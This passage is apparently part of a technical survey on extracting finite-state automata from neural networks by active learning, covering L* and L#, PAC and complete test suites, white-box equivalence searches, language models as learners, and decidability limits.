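Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, presented L#, which works directly on the tree of all sequences observed so far. Two nodes of this tree are "apart" if the learner has run the same continuation from both and seen different outputs. The basis is a set of nodes that are all apart from one another, so each is certainly a different state. The frontier consists of the nodes one input beyond the basis. The learner applies four rules:

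1. If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it joins the basis.
2. If the learner has not yet tried some input from a basis node, it tries it.
3. If a frontier node could still match two basis nodes, the learner runs the continuation that separates those two. The answer rules out at least one of them.
4. If none of these rules applies, each frontier node has one possible match left. The learner builds the hypothesis and asks an equivalence query.

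On the heater, L# asks its first equivalence query after two output queries, h and o. The counterexample hhh is enough to put both h and hh in the basis. The learner then uses two output queries to try o from these states and, with the suffix hh, four more to identify the frontier nodes. The total is eight output queries, compared with 13 for L*.

Vaandrager and colleagues compared these algorithms on models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, with up to 66 states and 13 inputs. L* with binary search sent the most symbols during learning. A version of L# that chooses each input based on the previous outputs was among the fastest on every model. L# needed between kn and 4kn output queries, far fewer than the worst case. If this held for the truck simulation, with its six inputs and 6,011 states, learning would take 36,000 to 144,000 queries, whereas Wissmann's bound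 is above 250 million. However, the tree can outgrow the computer's memory. The prototype failed on an industrial model with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, whose tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

Koenders and Moerman save queries by learning a separate machine for each output symbol that records only whether this output occurs. One of their test machines has 10,000 states, but the separate machines for it have 95 states in total. On another set of benchmarks, where the components share outputs, the method did worse than L*. The method could be useful for a simulator with many output classes where only one, such as "crash", matters for safety.

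### When the choice of learner matters

The choice of learner often matters less for a neural network than for a card reader that answers one query at a time. A graphics processor can run thousands of sequences in one batch, and L* fills its table in blocks of cells whose queries don't depend on each other. The 13 runs of L* on the heater fit into four batches and the eight runs of L# fit into three, so the difference in time would be negligible. With a recurrent network, the learner can also save the hidden vector reached after each prefix, so that each query only has to run the suffix.

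Rounding errors can depend on batch size, so a sequence close to a decision boundary may get different answers in different batches. The program should store the first answer and reuse it.

The savings matter when the automaton is large. A table for the trucks would have 36,067 rows, so each new suffix would add about 36,000 cells. The savings also matter when each step is slow, as in a simulator that generates images, or when counterexamples are long.

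Even then, the learner may not account for most of the symbols sent. When Vaandrager and colleagues also counted the symbols sent in the search for counterexamples, all the algorithms had very similar totals, probably because most of the symbols came from the search. If queries are limited, it is therefore probably best to use any modern learner and put the effort into the search.

### Extraction from transformers

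Two groups applied these methods to transformers in 2024. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun first trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's decisions and internal vectors, then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to that network. They tested BERT-type transformers, a common design for classifying text, on 16 regular languages. For eight languages, the automaton agreed with the transformer on every sequence in the sample. For four of the five languages that the transformer had failed to learn, agreement was only 69% to 76%.

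Some automata for poorly learned languages had about 30 states, although the languages typically need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformers memorise patterns instead of generalising. But the extra states may come from the imitation, which agreed with the transformer on only 53% to 78% of sequences for those four languages. On the fifth language, sequences with an odd number of ones, the imitation agreed with the transformer about half the time, yet the automaton extracted from it agreed 99.6% of the time.

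Adriaensen and Maene worked without an imitation and extracted the correct two-state automaton for this language in two of three runs, even though their transformers followed the rule only on short sequences. On sequences of length 100, the automata and the transformers agreed on an average of 49.6% of the last ten outputs. The search for counterexamples had stopped before reaching the lengths at which the transformers fail. A small, correct-looking automaton is therefore weak evidence of how a transformer behaves on inputs longer than those in the search.

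Their method worked better for finding out what a network had learned from one-sided data. They trained some transformers only on sequences in the language, so the training data didn't include what happens after a mistake. For the language of sequences of only ones, the networks got 0% of the last ten outputs right on a test set that included invalid sequences. The extracted automata reproduced the networks' outputs perfectly, and each was the target machine without the state for invalid sequences. A simulator trained only on successful runs might also lack its failure states.

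There seems to be no direct successor from 2025 or 2026 that extracts Mealy or Moore machines from much larger transformers by queries. The black-box learner of da Silva and Yovine, which also applies to transformers, comes close. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) constructs finite-state machines for agents built on large language models, but it learns them passively from recorded traces. These machines take milliseconds to build and help predict an agent's next step or failure.

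### Language models as learners and teachers

A language model can also take the place of L* and ask the questions. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models could identify 80 hidden DFAs with two to nine states and two input symbols. The models could ask membership and equivalence queries, which a program that knew the hidden DFA answered without error. For each DFA, a model could ask at most twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT needed.

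L* and TTT identified all 80 DFAs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 85% of the DFAs with four or five states, but no model identified more than 25% of those with eight or nine. When Gemini 3.1 Pro did identify a DFA with eight or nine states, it used about 45.8% more queries than TTT. The three models that ran without reasoning, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, identified no DFAs with four or more states.

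Menaged and colleagues then gave the answers from each failed run to standard passive learning algorithms. In some cases, one of these algorithms found the correct DFA, so the model had collected enough information but inferred the wrong DFA from it. In others, none did, which suggests that the model had chosen the wrong queries. As the runs grew longer, the models also wasted queries by repeating questions or proposing hypotheses that earlier answers had already ruled out, which L* and TTT never do. After about 60 steps, these made up about 20% of the queries even for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model.

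On easy targets, the models sometimes needed fewer queries than the algorithms. For the language of all words with at least one b, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed three equivalence queries and no membership queries, whereas L* took six queries in total and TTT nine. But relying on equivalence queries this way depends on their being answered perfectly and counted the same as any other query. In 92.5% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more equivalence queries than the hidden DFA had states, which the classical algorithms never do. With a neural network as the teacher, each equivalence query would require a long and uncertain search.

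Such agents can probably do better in practice than they did in this experiment. The models could not run code, which ruled out executing L*, and they could not see their own reasoning from earlier steps. Newer models may also do better. But the 480 runs cost about $1,200 in total, and single runs took up to 20 hours, so there is little reason to use a language model where L* applies.

In *CEDAR* (2026), a language model answers the membership queries, and the learned automaton guides an agent through a task in an environment. The automaton is meant to capture the task, not the language model, so the model's answers can be wrong. CEDAR therefore uses CAPAL, an algorithm from *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* for teachers that may repeat the same wrong answer to a query but give valid counterexamples. CEDAR gets its counterexamples from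 the environment. The agent follows a shortest path through the automaton to an accepting state, and if no path works or the task is still not done at the end, the learner receives the trace. Learning stops when an execution succeeds, so the parts of the automaton that the agent never used remain untested.

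## Searching for disagreements when equivalence cannot be decided

The learner must replace the equivalence query with a finite search for a sequence on which the network and the hypothesis differ. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that for any finite set of tests, some Mealy machine passes all of them and still differs from the hypothesis.

A search that finds no disagreement is informative only under some assumption. Random testing relies on a sampling distribution, and complete test suites rely on a limit on the number of states. White-box methods use the network's hidden vectors and rely on similar vectors leading to similar behavior.

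### Random sequences with a PAC guarantee

The simplest search is to draw sequences at random, run each on both the network and the hypothesis, and stop at the first difference. If enough tests show no difference, the learner accepts the hypothesis. We can calculate how many tests are enough using Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Mayr and Yovine applied this theory to extracting automata from neural networks in 2018.

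The user chooses a sampling distribution D, a tolerated error rate ε and a tolerated failure probability δ. For the r-th hypothesis, the number of tests is

mᵣ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + r · ln 2),

rounded up. To derive this, suppose that a hypothesis is wrong on a share of at least ε of the sequences drawn from D. It passes one test with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−εm). The learner may propose many hypotheses, and every bad one gets its own chance to slip through. The formula therefore allows round r a failure probability of only δ/2ʳ. Setting exp(−εm) equal to δ/2ʳ and solving for m gives mᵣ. The allowances δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on never add up to more than δ, however many rounds there are.

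With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner therefore never accepts a hypothesis that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of sequences drawn from D. This guarantee holds for any network, including one with infinitely many states, and requires no access to the network's internals.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first round takes 369 tests and each later round takes about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth takes 993. Halving δ adds only about 69 tests to each round, while halving ε doubles the number of tests.

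### What random tests miss

Suppose the heater network is correct except for one wrong output at the end of one particular sequence of 12 inputs, and the current hypothesis is the three-state machine. There are 4,096 sequences of this length, so a uniformly random test of length 12 finds the fault with a probability of 1 in 4,096. The 369 tests of the first round find it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/4096)³⁶⁹ ≈ 8.6%.

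Finding a disagreement with 95% probability takes about 12,270 tests. The PAC guarantee still holds, because the hypothesis is wrong on 0.024% of sequences, far less than the 1% the user agreed to tolerate.

The user could set ε to 1/4096, which raises the first round to 15,110 tests. A graphics processor can run that many quickly, but the approach doesn't scale to more inputs or longer sequences. With six inputs instead of two, as in the truck simulation, there are about 2.2 billion sequences of length 12. With two inputs and a fault after 40 steps, detecting the fault with 95% probability takes more than three trillion tests.

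The chance of finding a fault also depends on what kind it is. If the network errs whenever these 12 inputs occur anywhere in a run, long tests help a lot. For most patterns of length 12, a random run of 1,000 inputs has about a 21% chance of containing the pattern, so a few dozen such runs would almost certainly reveal the fault.

The choice of D matters even more. Suppose a thermostat begins one run in ten with exactly the 12 inputs that trigger the fault. The three-state machine is then wrong on 10% of the thermostat's sequences, but on only 0.024% of uniform ones. Drawing 369 sequences from the thermostat's runs would almost certainly expose the fault. A PAC guarantee for uniform sequences is therefore of little use for a simulator that will only receive the actions of a particular controller.

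Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, observed such misses with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. One network had learned to recognise sequences that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. In the first run, the extracted automaton returned to its initial state after a wrong digit instead of rejecting the sequence permanently, so it accepted sequences in which a wrong digit was followed by 1 to 5 in order. Only 24 of 8,928 test sequences contained this pattern, so the automaton was well within the tolerated error.

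Zuurmond then repeated the extraction 200 times. The automaton matched the intended language in 119 runs and reproduced at least one of the network's mistakes in five. With δ = 0.01, none of the runs had the error with wrong digits, and eight reproduced a mistake of the network. The improvement is larger than one would expect from the formula, since changing δ adds only 161 tests per round.

The small number of reproduced mistakes is the more worrying result for someone who wants to find a network's faults. The network misclassified 38 of the 8,928 test sequences, but most of the automata reproduced none of its mistakes. In two other cases, extraction returned the correct automaton for the language although the network was only about 99% accurate. A PAC search tends to return the behaviour that the network shows nearly all the time, and an analyst could easily take an automaton without mistakes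 as evidence that the network has no faults.

### Test suites that are complete up to a bound

Conformance testing chooses sequences systematically, based on the hypothesis. The classical procedure is the W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed independently in the 1970s. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it in terms of two sets of sequences:

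- A state cover C contains the empty sequence and, for every state of the hypothesis, a sequence that leads there.
- A characterisation set W contains, for every two different states, a suffix on which their outputs differ.

L* has already found such sets, since the prefixes of its upper rows form a state cover and its columns form a characterisation set. With Σ for the input alphabet and a chosen number k, the test suite is

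C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W.

Each test goes to a state of the hypothesis, continues with up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, and ends with a suffix that identifies the state it should have reached. By the completeness theorem, if the hypothesis has n states, and the system has at most n + k states and passes every test, then the two agree on every input sequence. Unlike the PAC guarantee, this guarantee is not probabilistic and allows no error.

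To prove this, suppose the system passes all tests. The sequences in C then lead to n states of the system that the suffixes in W distinguish. If W leaves some of the system's other states undistinguished, putting one arbitrary input before the suffixes separates at least one further group of states, and so does each additional input until no more can be separated. The system has at most k states beyond these n, so k additional inputs are enough. Take any transition of the hypothesis, from the state of prefix c on input a to the state of prefix c′. Because the system passed the tests, it gives the same outputs after ca as after c′ on all these longer suffixes, so ca and c′ lead to equivalent states. Every transition of the system therefore matches one of the hypothesis.

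For the heater, C consists of the empty sequence, h and hh, and the suffix hh is enough for W. With k = 0, after removing repetitions and tests that are merely the beginning of others, only four tests remain: ohh, hohh, hhohh and hhhhh. Any machine with at most three states that passes these four tests is equivalent to the heater. In general the suite has 2^(k+2) tests:

| Extra states allowed (k) | Tests for the heater |
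|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 12 | 16,384 |
| 39 | about 2.2 trillion |

A network with a single fault after 12 inputs needs at most 12 extra states, one for each step on the way to the fault. The suite for k = 12 therefore finds the fault with certainty, using a third more tests than random sampling needs for a 95% chance of finding it. Running all 4,096 sequences of length 12 would also find it, but this requires knowing the right length in advance. For the network that misses its alarm on the 41st consecutive h, the exact machine has 42 states, so the theorem requires k = 39. The suite for k = 39 has far too many tests to run, even though one long run of h inputs would expose the fault.

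More inputs make the growth steeper. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives the growth as |I|ᵏ, where |I| is the number of input symbols and k is the number of extra states, and calls the suites prohibitively large even for small k. For the truck simulation's last hypothesis, with 6,011 states and six inputs, allowing three extra states would take at least 6.5 million tests, while the researchers ran about 260,000 in the whole project.

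Someone testing a card reader may be able to choose k by estimating how many states its programmers had in mind, but there is no comparable basis for choosing k for a neural network. The number of states needed for the language it was trained on doesn't help, because reproducing the network's mistakes can require many more. The network's own size does give a bound, but it is too large to be useful. A recurrent network whose hidden vector holds 50 numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states.

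*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* replaces the general bound with narrower assumptions about how the system's structure relates to the hypothesis's. This gives three kinds of smaller test suite, each complete if its assumption holds. The method combines several suites and accounts for which ones found counterexamples in earlier rounds. This approach seems sensible for networks too, although nobody can check the assumptions there either.

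### Sampling from the suite

The random-W method uses the same structure as these tests but is not complete. It picks a state of the hypothesis, follows the known sequence to that state, adds a random sequence of inputs, and ends with a suffix from W. It repeats this until it finds a difference or reaches a fixed number of tests. Because the random part can be long, the method can reach faults that would require an impractically large k in a complete suite.

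With a small hypothesis, this isn't necessarily better than uniform sampling. Suppose the method starts from each of the heater's three states equally often and then adds at least 12 random inputs. If the faulty sequence begins with hh, tests from all three states can find it, and those that start with h or hh already contain its first inputs. The chance per test is then about 1 in 1,755. If the faulty sequence begins with o, the tests that start with h or hh cannot find it, and the chance falls to 1 in 12,288. With uniform sampling, the chance is 1 in 4,096 in either case.

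The advantage comes once the hypothesis has grown. Suppose an earlier counterexample led the learner to add states for the beginning of the faulty sequence. The hypothesis now has 11 states, and the first eight inputs of the sequence lead to one of them. One test in 11 starts from that state, and its next four inputs match the rest of the sequence one time in 16, so each test has a 1 in 176 chance of reproducing the sequence. Uniform sampling starts from the beginning each time, so its chance is still 1 in 4,096.

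Another variant, the transition-focus search, walks through the hypothesis and mostly chooses inputs that lead to a different state. This is useful if most inputs leave the state unchanged, as letters do in a string of brackets.

These methods lose the PAC guarantee for the user's chosen distribution because their tests depend on the current hypothesis. Passing many tests is evidence about sequences selected using that hypothesis, but it doesn't establish an error rate on ordinary inputs.

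### Comparing the hypothesis with hidden states

If the hidden vectors of a recurrent network are available, the search can use them to decide which sequences are worth running. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of hidden vectors into a finite number of regions and treat each region as one state. This gives a second automaton, which the program explores side by side with the hypothesis:

1. At the start, all hidden vectors belong to one region.
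2. The program runs the network from its initial vector, trying every input. For each region it reaches, it notes which state the hypothesis is in after the same inputs. It doesn't continue from a region that it has already explored.
3. If the network and the hypothesis classify the current sequence differently, that sequence is a counterexample.
4. If two sequences u and v lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis, something is wrong. The hypothesis is minimal, so there is a suffix s that its two states classify differently. The program runs us and vs on the network. If the hypothesis is wrong about either, the learner gets a counterexample. If it is right about both, the region is too coarse, and the program splits it and starts exploring again.
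5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, the program accepts the hypothesis.

In the heater example, suppose that the vectors after h and hh lie in the same region, but the three-state hypothesis puts these histories in different states. The suffix h distinguishes the two states, so the program runs the network on hh and hhh. The network outputs ok for the last input of hh and alarm for the last input of hhh, as the hypothesis predicts. The program therefore keeps the hypothesis and splits the region.

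To split a region, Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the new vector from those already seen there. Each split adds only one region, which keeps the exploration small. Older methods fixed the regions in advance. Even dividing each coordinate of a 50-number vector in two gives 2⁵⁰ regions. On the networks in this study, this division produced automata, many of them incomplete, with up to about 100,000 states.

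Every counterexample from this search is real, because the search checks each one against the network. But Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network. The search can miss errors because it does not continue from regions it has already explored, which assumes that all vectors in a region behave the same way on later inputs. For example, one network misses its alarm on the 41st h. If its vectors after two and three h inputs fall into the same region, the exploration stops there and the search accepts the three-state machine without testing a 41st h.

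The search can also stop almost immediately. With a single region and a one-state hypothesis, no conflict can arise, so the search would accept the one-state heater without an alarm. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much finer, along ten coordinates at once, and check some extra sequences before accepting a hypothesis. When they removed these measures, the program accepted most first hypotheses without finding a counterexample, and accuracy fell sharply.

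They tested the method with these measures on 180 networks trained on 30 random languages, limiting each extraction to 30 seconds. When a network had learned its language perfectly, the extracted automaton agreed with it on every random word tried, up to 1,000 symbols long. This is a good result, but testing on random words could miss the same rare faults as a random search.

For simple languages, a white-box search that uses the network's hidden states may be unnecessary. Random sampling with up to 1,000 words per equivalence query also recovered all seven Tomita languages, taking about ten seconds each, compared with less than one for the white-box search. The white-box search was far better when random words almost never belong to the language. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. The white-box search soon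 found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, whereas random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

Weiss and colleagues did not obtain a usable automaton for the email network. One hypothesis had 134 states and did hardly better than chance on the training data, and the next was still unfinished when time ran out. In such cases the search is still useful for finding faults, even though learning fails.

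On 40 networks that had learned their languages imperfectly, most of the effort went into processing counterexamples, so a better search for them cannot fix this problem. The equivalence checks took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every extraction with a limit of 1,000 seconds, L* spent at least 314 seconds refining a single hypothesis. For well-behaved systems, most of the effort goes into finding counterexamples.

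### Splitting with hyperplanes

Training a classifier for every split takes time. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, use a simple formula instead. If the vectors a and b need to be in different regions, the boundary is the plane halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. A vector x belongs on b's side if

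(b − a) · (x − (a + b)/2) > 0.

They tested this on networks with 16 hidden units, trained on the seven Tomita languages and 20 other small ones. The program tries input sequences in order of length. It stops after going more than five symbols beyond the last counterexample, after more than ten splits without a new one, or after ten seconds.

For LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, 25 of the 27 automata agreed with the network on every test sequence. For GRUs, a simpler type, 23 did. One of the LSTM failures was on the task of checking whether the fifth symbol from the end is a 1. An automaton needs 32 states for this because it has to remember the last five symbols. The program had found only 28 when its ten seconds were up, and the automaton agreed with the network on 68% of sequences.

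Extraction was significantly faster than with support vector machines, although many runs with both methods used all ten seconds. Starting from clusters of hidden vectors instead of a single region reduced the number of splits but saved no time overall.

The agreement figures offer limited reassurance because the test set covered only the sequence lengths used in training and in the search. It contained all sequences up to length 15 for languages with two symbols, and up to length 10 for those with three. Neither the search nor the evaluation can show whether a network goes wrong on longer sequences. It is also unclear how much the regions contribute. According to the published pseudocode, the program runs every sequence on the network anyway, so comparing the outputs directly should find the same counterexamples. Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

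### Do hidden vectors cluster by state?

White-box searches work well if hidden vectors that lie close together lead to the same future outputs. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), using 59 regular languages with known automata. They trained 1,416 recurrent networks and kept the 1,350 with an accuracy of at least 80%. For each network, they recorded about 10,000 hidden vectors and labelled each with the state the correct automaton reached after the same inputs.

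A linear classifier given these labels separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks, so the vectors usually encode the state in a simple form. But someone extracting an automaton from an unknown network has no labels and has to find the groups from the vectors alone.

To measure how well this works, Muškardin and colleagues used the entropy of the state labels within each cluster. It is 0 if all vectors in a cluster belong to one state, and 1 if they are spread evenly over all states. K-means, a common clustering method, requires the user to choose the number of clusters. With eight times as many clusters as the automaton has states, it gave a perfect result for 783 of the 1,350 networks (58%). The entropy averaged 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case.

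Another method, mean shift, clustered the vectors of 1,331 networks perfectly at its finest setting. However, it sometimes produced 1,500 clusters for 2,500 vectors, and clusters with one or two members are nearly always pure. GRU networks were the easiest to cluster, and clusters became purer as training made the networks more accurate.

Needing more clusters than states is harmless, since an algorithm can merge equivalent states afterwards. Clusters that mix states are a problem for a white-box search, because it may stop exploring at a vector whose continuations it has never tried. Weiss and colleagues' method can split regions later, but only if the exploration finds a conflict. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clustering alone is not reliable enough for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving. Their networks were also small and mostly accurate, so the results may be worse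 for a large simulator.

### The three searches on the same networks

Muškardin also compared the searches directly, by running L* with each of them on networks trained on the Tomita languages. The networks had two layers of 50 units and were 100% accurate on their training and validation data. The PAC search used ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, with random sequences of 4 to 20 symbols. The white-box search was Weiss and colleagues' original program, and the model-guided search was random-W. Each extraction had at most 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets, next to the size of the smallest automaton for the intended language:

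| Tomita language | Intended | White-box | PAC | Random-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 4 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 5 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

The third language shows most clearly how much the result depends on the search. It contains all sequences of zeros and ones in which no odd run of ones is followed later by an odd run of zeros. The white-box and PAC searches both stopped at the correct five-state automaton, as if the network had learned the language perfectly. Random-W found further counterexamples, and the next two hypotheses had 60 and 350 states. Since the five-state automaton recognizes exactly the intended language, the network misclassifies every sequence on which it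 disagrees with that automaton.

Another series of hypotheses for the same language shows why the search gets easier after the first such mistake:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, random-W | 1 | 4 | 5 | 26 | 39 | 257 | 291 | 316 | 346 | 431 |
| Tests until a counterexample | 4 | 5 | 1,428 | 11 | 124 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 13 | – |

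Random-W needed 1,428 tests to refute the five-state automaton, but never more than 124 to refute each later one. The new states mark histories where the network behaves unexpectedly, and later tests start from there. The PAC search also got past five states in this case, but it stopped at 46. Its reported test counts are hard to interpret because the thesis gives 33,929 tests for refuting the five-state automaton, while the formula allows only 6,685 in the third round with these settings. Perhaps the figure counts single inputs instead of whole sequences.

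The white-box search returned an automaton with only two states for the seventh language, fewer than the language requires. This looks like the early stopping that Weiss and colleagues describe. In their later experiments, the extraction recovered this language correctly, but the first counterexample came from the extra random samples, not from the hidden states.

Muškardin treats the largest automaton as the most accurate. This is reasonable, because every state that L* adds reflects a real difference in the network's answers. But size doesn't measure how often an automaton is right, and the comparison doesn't include agreement rates on a common set of sequences. The PAC guarantee implies that the five-state automaton probably agrees with the network on more than 99.9% of random sequences of 4 to 20 symbols. It is also much more useful than one with 3,945 states for understanding what the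 network usually does. The large automaton is better for finding faults, but it may still differ from the network, because the search that produced it ended when it ran out of time or counterexamples.

The fourth language is the only one for which all three searches returned the same small automaton. The searches are quite different and none found a mistake in this network, but that does not prove it is exactly right.

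### Dividing up the tests

The searches miss different counterexamples, so it makes sense to combine them. Trying stored training and test sequences first takes little compute, and they often contain rare but meaningful inputs, such as valid email addresses, that random sampling would almost never produce. Random-W is probably the best default after that. It works with any architecture, and in Muškardin's comparison it found at least as many counterexamples as the other searches for every language. For recurrent networks, a white-box search can add sequences that random-W is unlikely to reach. When there is a safety property to check, replaying the violations that the hypothesis predicts can also find counterexamples.

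None of these tests gives an error rate for the sequences that the network will meet in use. The best way to estimate that rate is to keep a separate random sample from the relevant distribution, such as runs of the controller that will use the simulator, and to test only the final hypothesis on it. Testing a single hypothesis requires no correction for repeated rounds, so 300 sequences without a disagreement are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If a sequence reveals a disagreement, the learner can use it as a counterexample, but the next hypothesis then needs a fresh sample and the larger number of tests that the PAC formula gives for repeated rounds.

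## Networks that no finite-state machine reproduces

L* is certain to finish only if some finite-state machine matches the network exactly. For some networks no such machine exists, and for others it is far too large to learn. In either case the learner keeps adding states until someone stops it.

### Stacks, counters and mistakes

In the 1990s Siegelmann and Sontag proved that idealised recurrent networks are Turing-complete, so they can carry out any computation a program can. The construction stores a stack of bits in a single hidden value, as the digits of a fraction in base 4. To push a bit, the network divides the fraction by four and puts a new digit first. To pop one, it multiplies by four and removes the digit in front of the point. Two such stacks are enough to simulate any program. However, the proof has little bearing on trained networks, because each stored bit takes up two binary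 digits and an ordinary 32-bit number, with 24 significant binary digits, has room for only about 12 bits.

Counting needs much less precision. Even at finite precision, an LSTM can simulate a machine with counters by adding to and subtracting from its memory cells, whereas a GRU cannot. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) studies state-space models, which multiply their hidden vector by a matrix and add a term for the input at each step. With a fixed number of bits, these models recognise only regular languages. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, even models with diagonal matrices can recognise sequences of n a's, then n b's, then n c's, which no finite automaton can do for every n.

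An automaton can also need many states to match a network that learned a simple task badly. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on a language like Zuurmond's, with the digits 1 to 5 in order among scattered letters. Seven states are enough for this language, and L* proposed the right automaton within ten seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepts "aca11". The hypothesis had 118 states when the 400-second time limit ran out. It had 441 states for a network trained on simple JSON lists, for which six are enough. Both networks were 100% accurate on their training and test data.

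### Why finite hardware doesn't help

Strictly, every real network is a finite-state machine, because a computer's memory is finite. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) treats transformers and recurrent networks as large finite automata. This makes equivalence decidable in principle, since a program could check every combination of a network state and a hypothesis state. But, as with complete test suites, the number of possible network states is far too large for this to be useful.

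A single counter is enough to make learning an exact automaton impractical. A 32-bit floating-point number can count in steps of one up to 16,777,216, after which adding one no longer changes it. A network that counts open brackets this way is therefore a finite machine with about 17 million states. If each counterexample reveals one more level of nesting, L* needs about 17 million equivalence queries. The resulting automaton would have a separate state for each nesting depth and would reproduce the network's rounding error. In practice, an exact match matters less than whether a small machine matches the network on the inputs that will occur.

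### What algorithms can and cannot decide

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves several limits on comparing these two kinds of model. Its networks are language models with one hidden layer, whose values can be fractions of any precision. They give each string a weight by multiplying the probabilities of its symbols and of an end marker. ReLU networks replace negative values with zero, and a network is consistent if the weights of all strings are probabilities that add up to one. The automata also give weights to strings. A probabilistic automaton may follow several paths for the same string, while a deterministic one follows only one.

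| Problem | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network give every string the same weight as a given automaton (deterministic probabilistic, probabilistic or weighted)? | ReLU | Undecidable |
| How far apart are the network and such an automaton, by any distance measure? | ReLU | Not computable |
| Does a given DFA accept any string that has at least weight c in the network? | ReLU | Undecidable |
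| Do the network and such an automaton agree on all strings up to length m? | ReLU | EXP-hard (exponential time in the worst case), with m written in binary |
| Does any string's weight differ by more than c between the network and a probabilistic automaton? | Consistent, any computable activation function | Decidable |
| Does any string up to length N differ by more than c? | Consistent, including LSTMs, GRUs and networks with two-bit precision | NP-hard (no fast algorithm is known) |

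The first result follows from the halting problem. For any program, one can build a ReLU network that simulates it, with one neuron that stays at 0 while the program runs and changes to 1 when it halts. While this neuron is 0, the network gives probability ½ to the letter a and ½ to the end of the string. A one-state automaton can give these same probabilities at every step. The network and this automaton agree on every string if and only if the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. The distance between a network and an automaton is not computable either, because a distance of zero means that the two agree.

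The result on DFAs matters most for safety, because a DFA can describe a set of forbidden sequences. No algorithm can determine, for every ReLU network, whether the network assigns at least a given probability to some forbidden sequence.

These are worst-case results about whole classes of networks, so a proof about one particular network may still be possible. Some of them are also weaker than they look. The proof for strings up to length m uses only one letter, which leaves m + 1 strings to compare. This is easy for m = 1,000, and the number of strings is exponential only in the number of digits in m. In the NP-hardness proof, the network gives the same weight to all strings of equal length, and the difficulty comes from the many paths through the automaton, so the proof doesn't cover deterministic automata. But it needs only two bits of precision, so the difficulty remains on real hardware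 with finite precision.

A simple algorithm for the decidable case goes through the strings one by one until both models have assigned at least 1 − c of their total probability. Each remaining string then has weight at most c in both models, so its two weights cannot differ by more than c. The algorithm requires a consistent network, and Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, points out that ReLU networks can be inconsistent and that no algorithm can always detect this. The measure is also weak for long strings. If two models each spread their probability evenly over a million strings and have no string in common, their distance is only 0.000001.

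### Networks that do match a finite machine

Some networks are finite automata by construction. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) gives a simple example, in which state i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each input symbol selects a matrix with a single 1 in every column, and multiplying by this matrix moves the 1 to the position of the next state. The network then reproduces the automaton exactly on inputs of any length.

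Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, proved a similar result for state-space models whose matrices don't depend on the input. Their model moves to the next state by adding the difference between that state's vector and the current one. The right difference depends on both the current state and the symbol, so the input has to contain both, and part of the automaton's computation happens outside the linear update.

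Training doesn't reliably produce an exact match. Fishell and colleagues generated 10,000 traces of 20 steps for each controller in a benchmark set and trained state-space models on most of them. The models reproduced 33.3% of the controllers perfectly, compared with 77.3% for L*, which could make its own queries. One model reproduced every test trace, yet its hidden vectors for different controller states overlapped. Clusters of these vectors matched the true states with a score of 0.414, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A lack of clustering in the hidden vectors therefore doesn't prove that the behaviour isn't finite-state.

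Alsmann and colleagues proved that state-space models with diagonal matrices and fixed precision cannot recognise even-length strings of a's. When such a model reads the same symbol repeatedly, its output eventually stops changing, but the correct answer alternates with each symbol. So if L* extracts the two-state automaton for even length from such a model, we know without further tests that the automaton disagrees with the model on some long string.

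### Balanced parentheses

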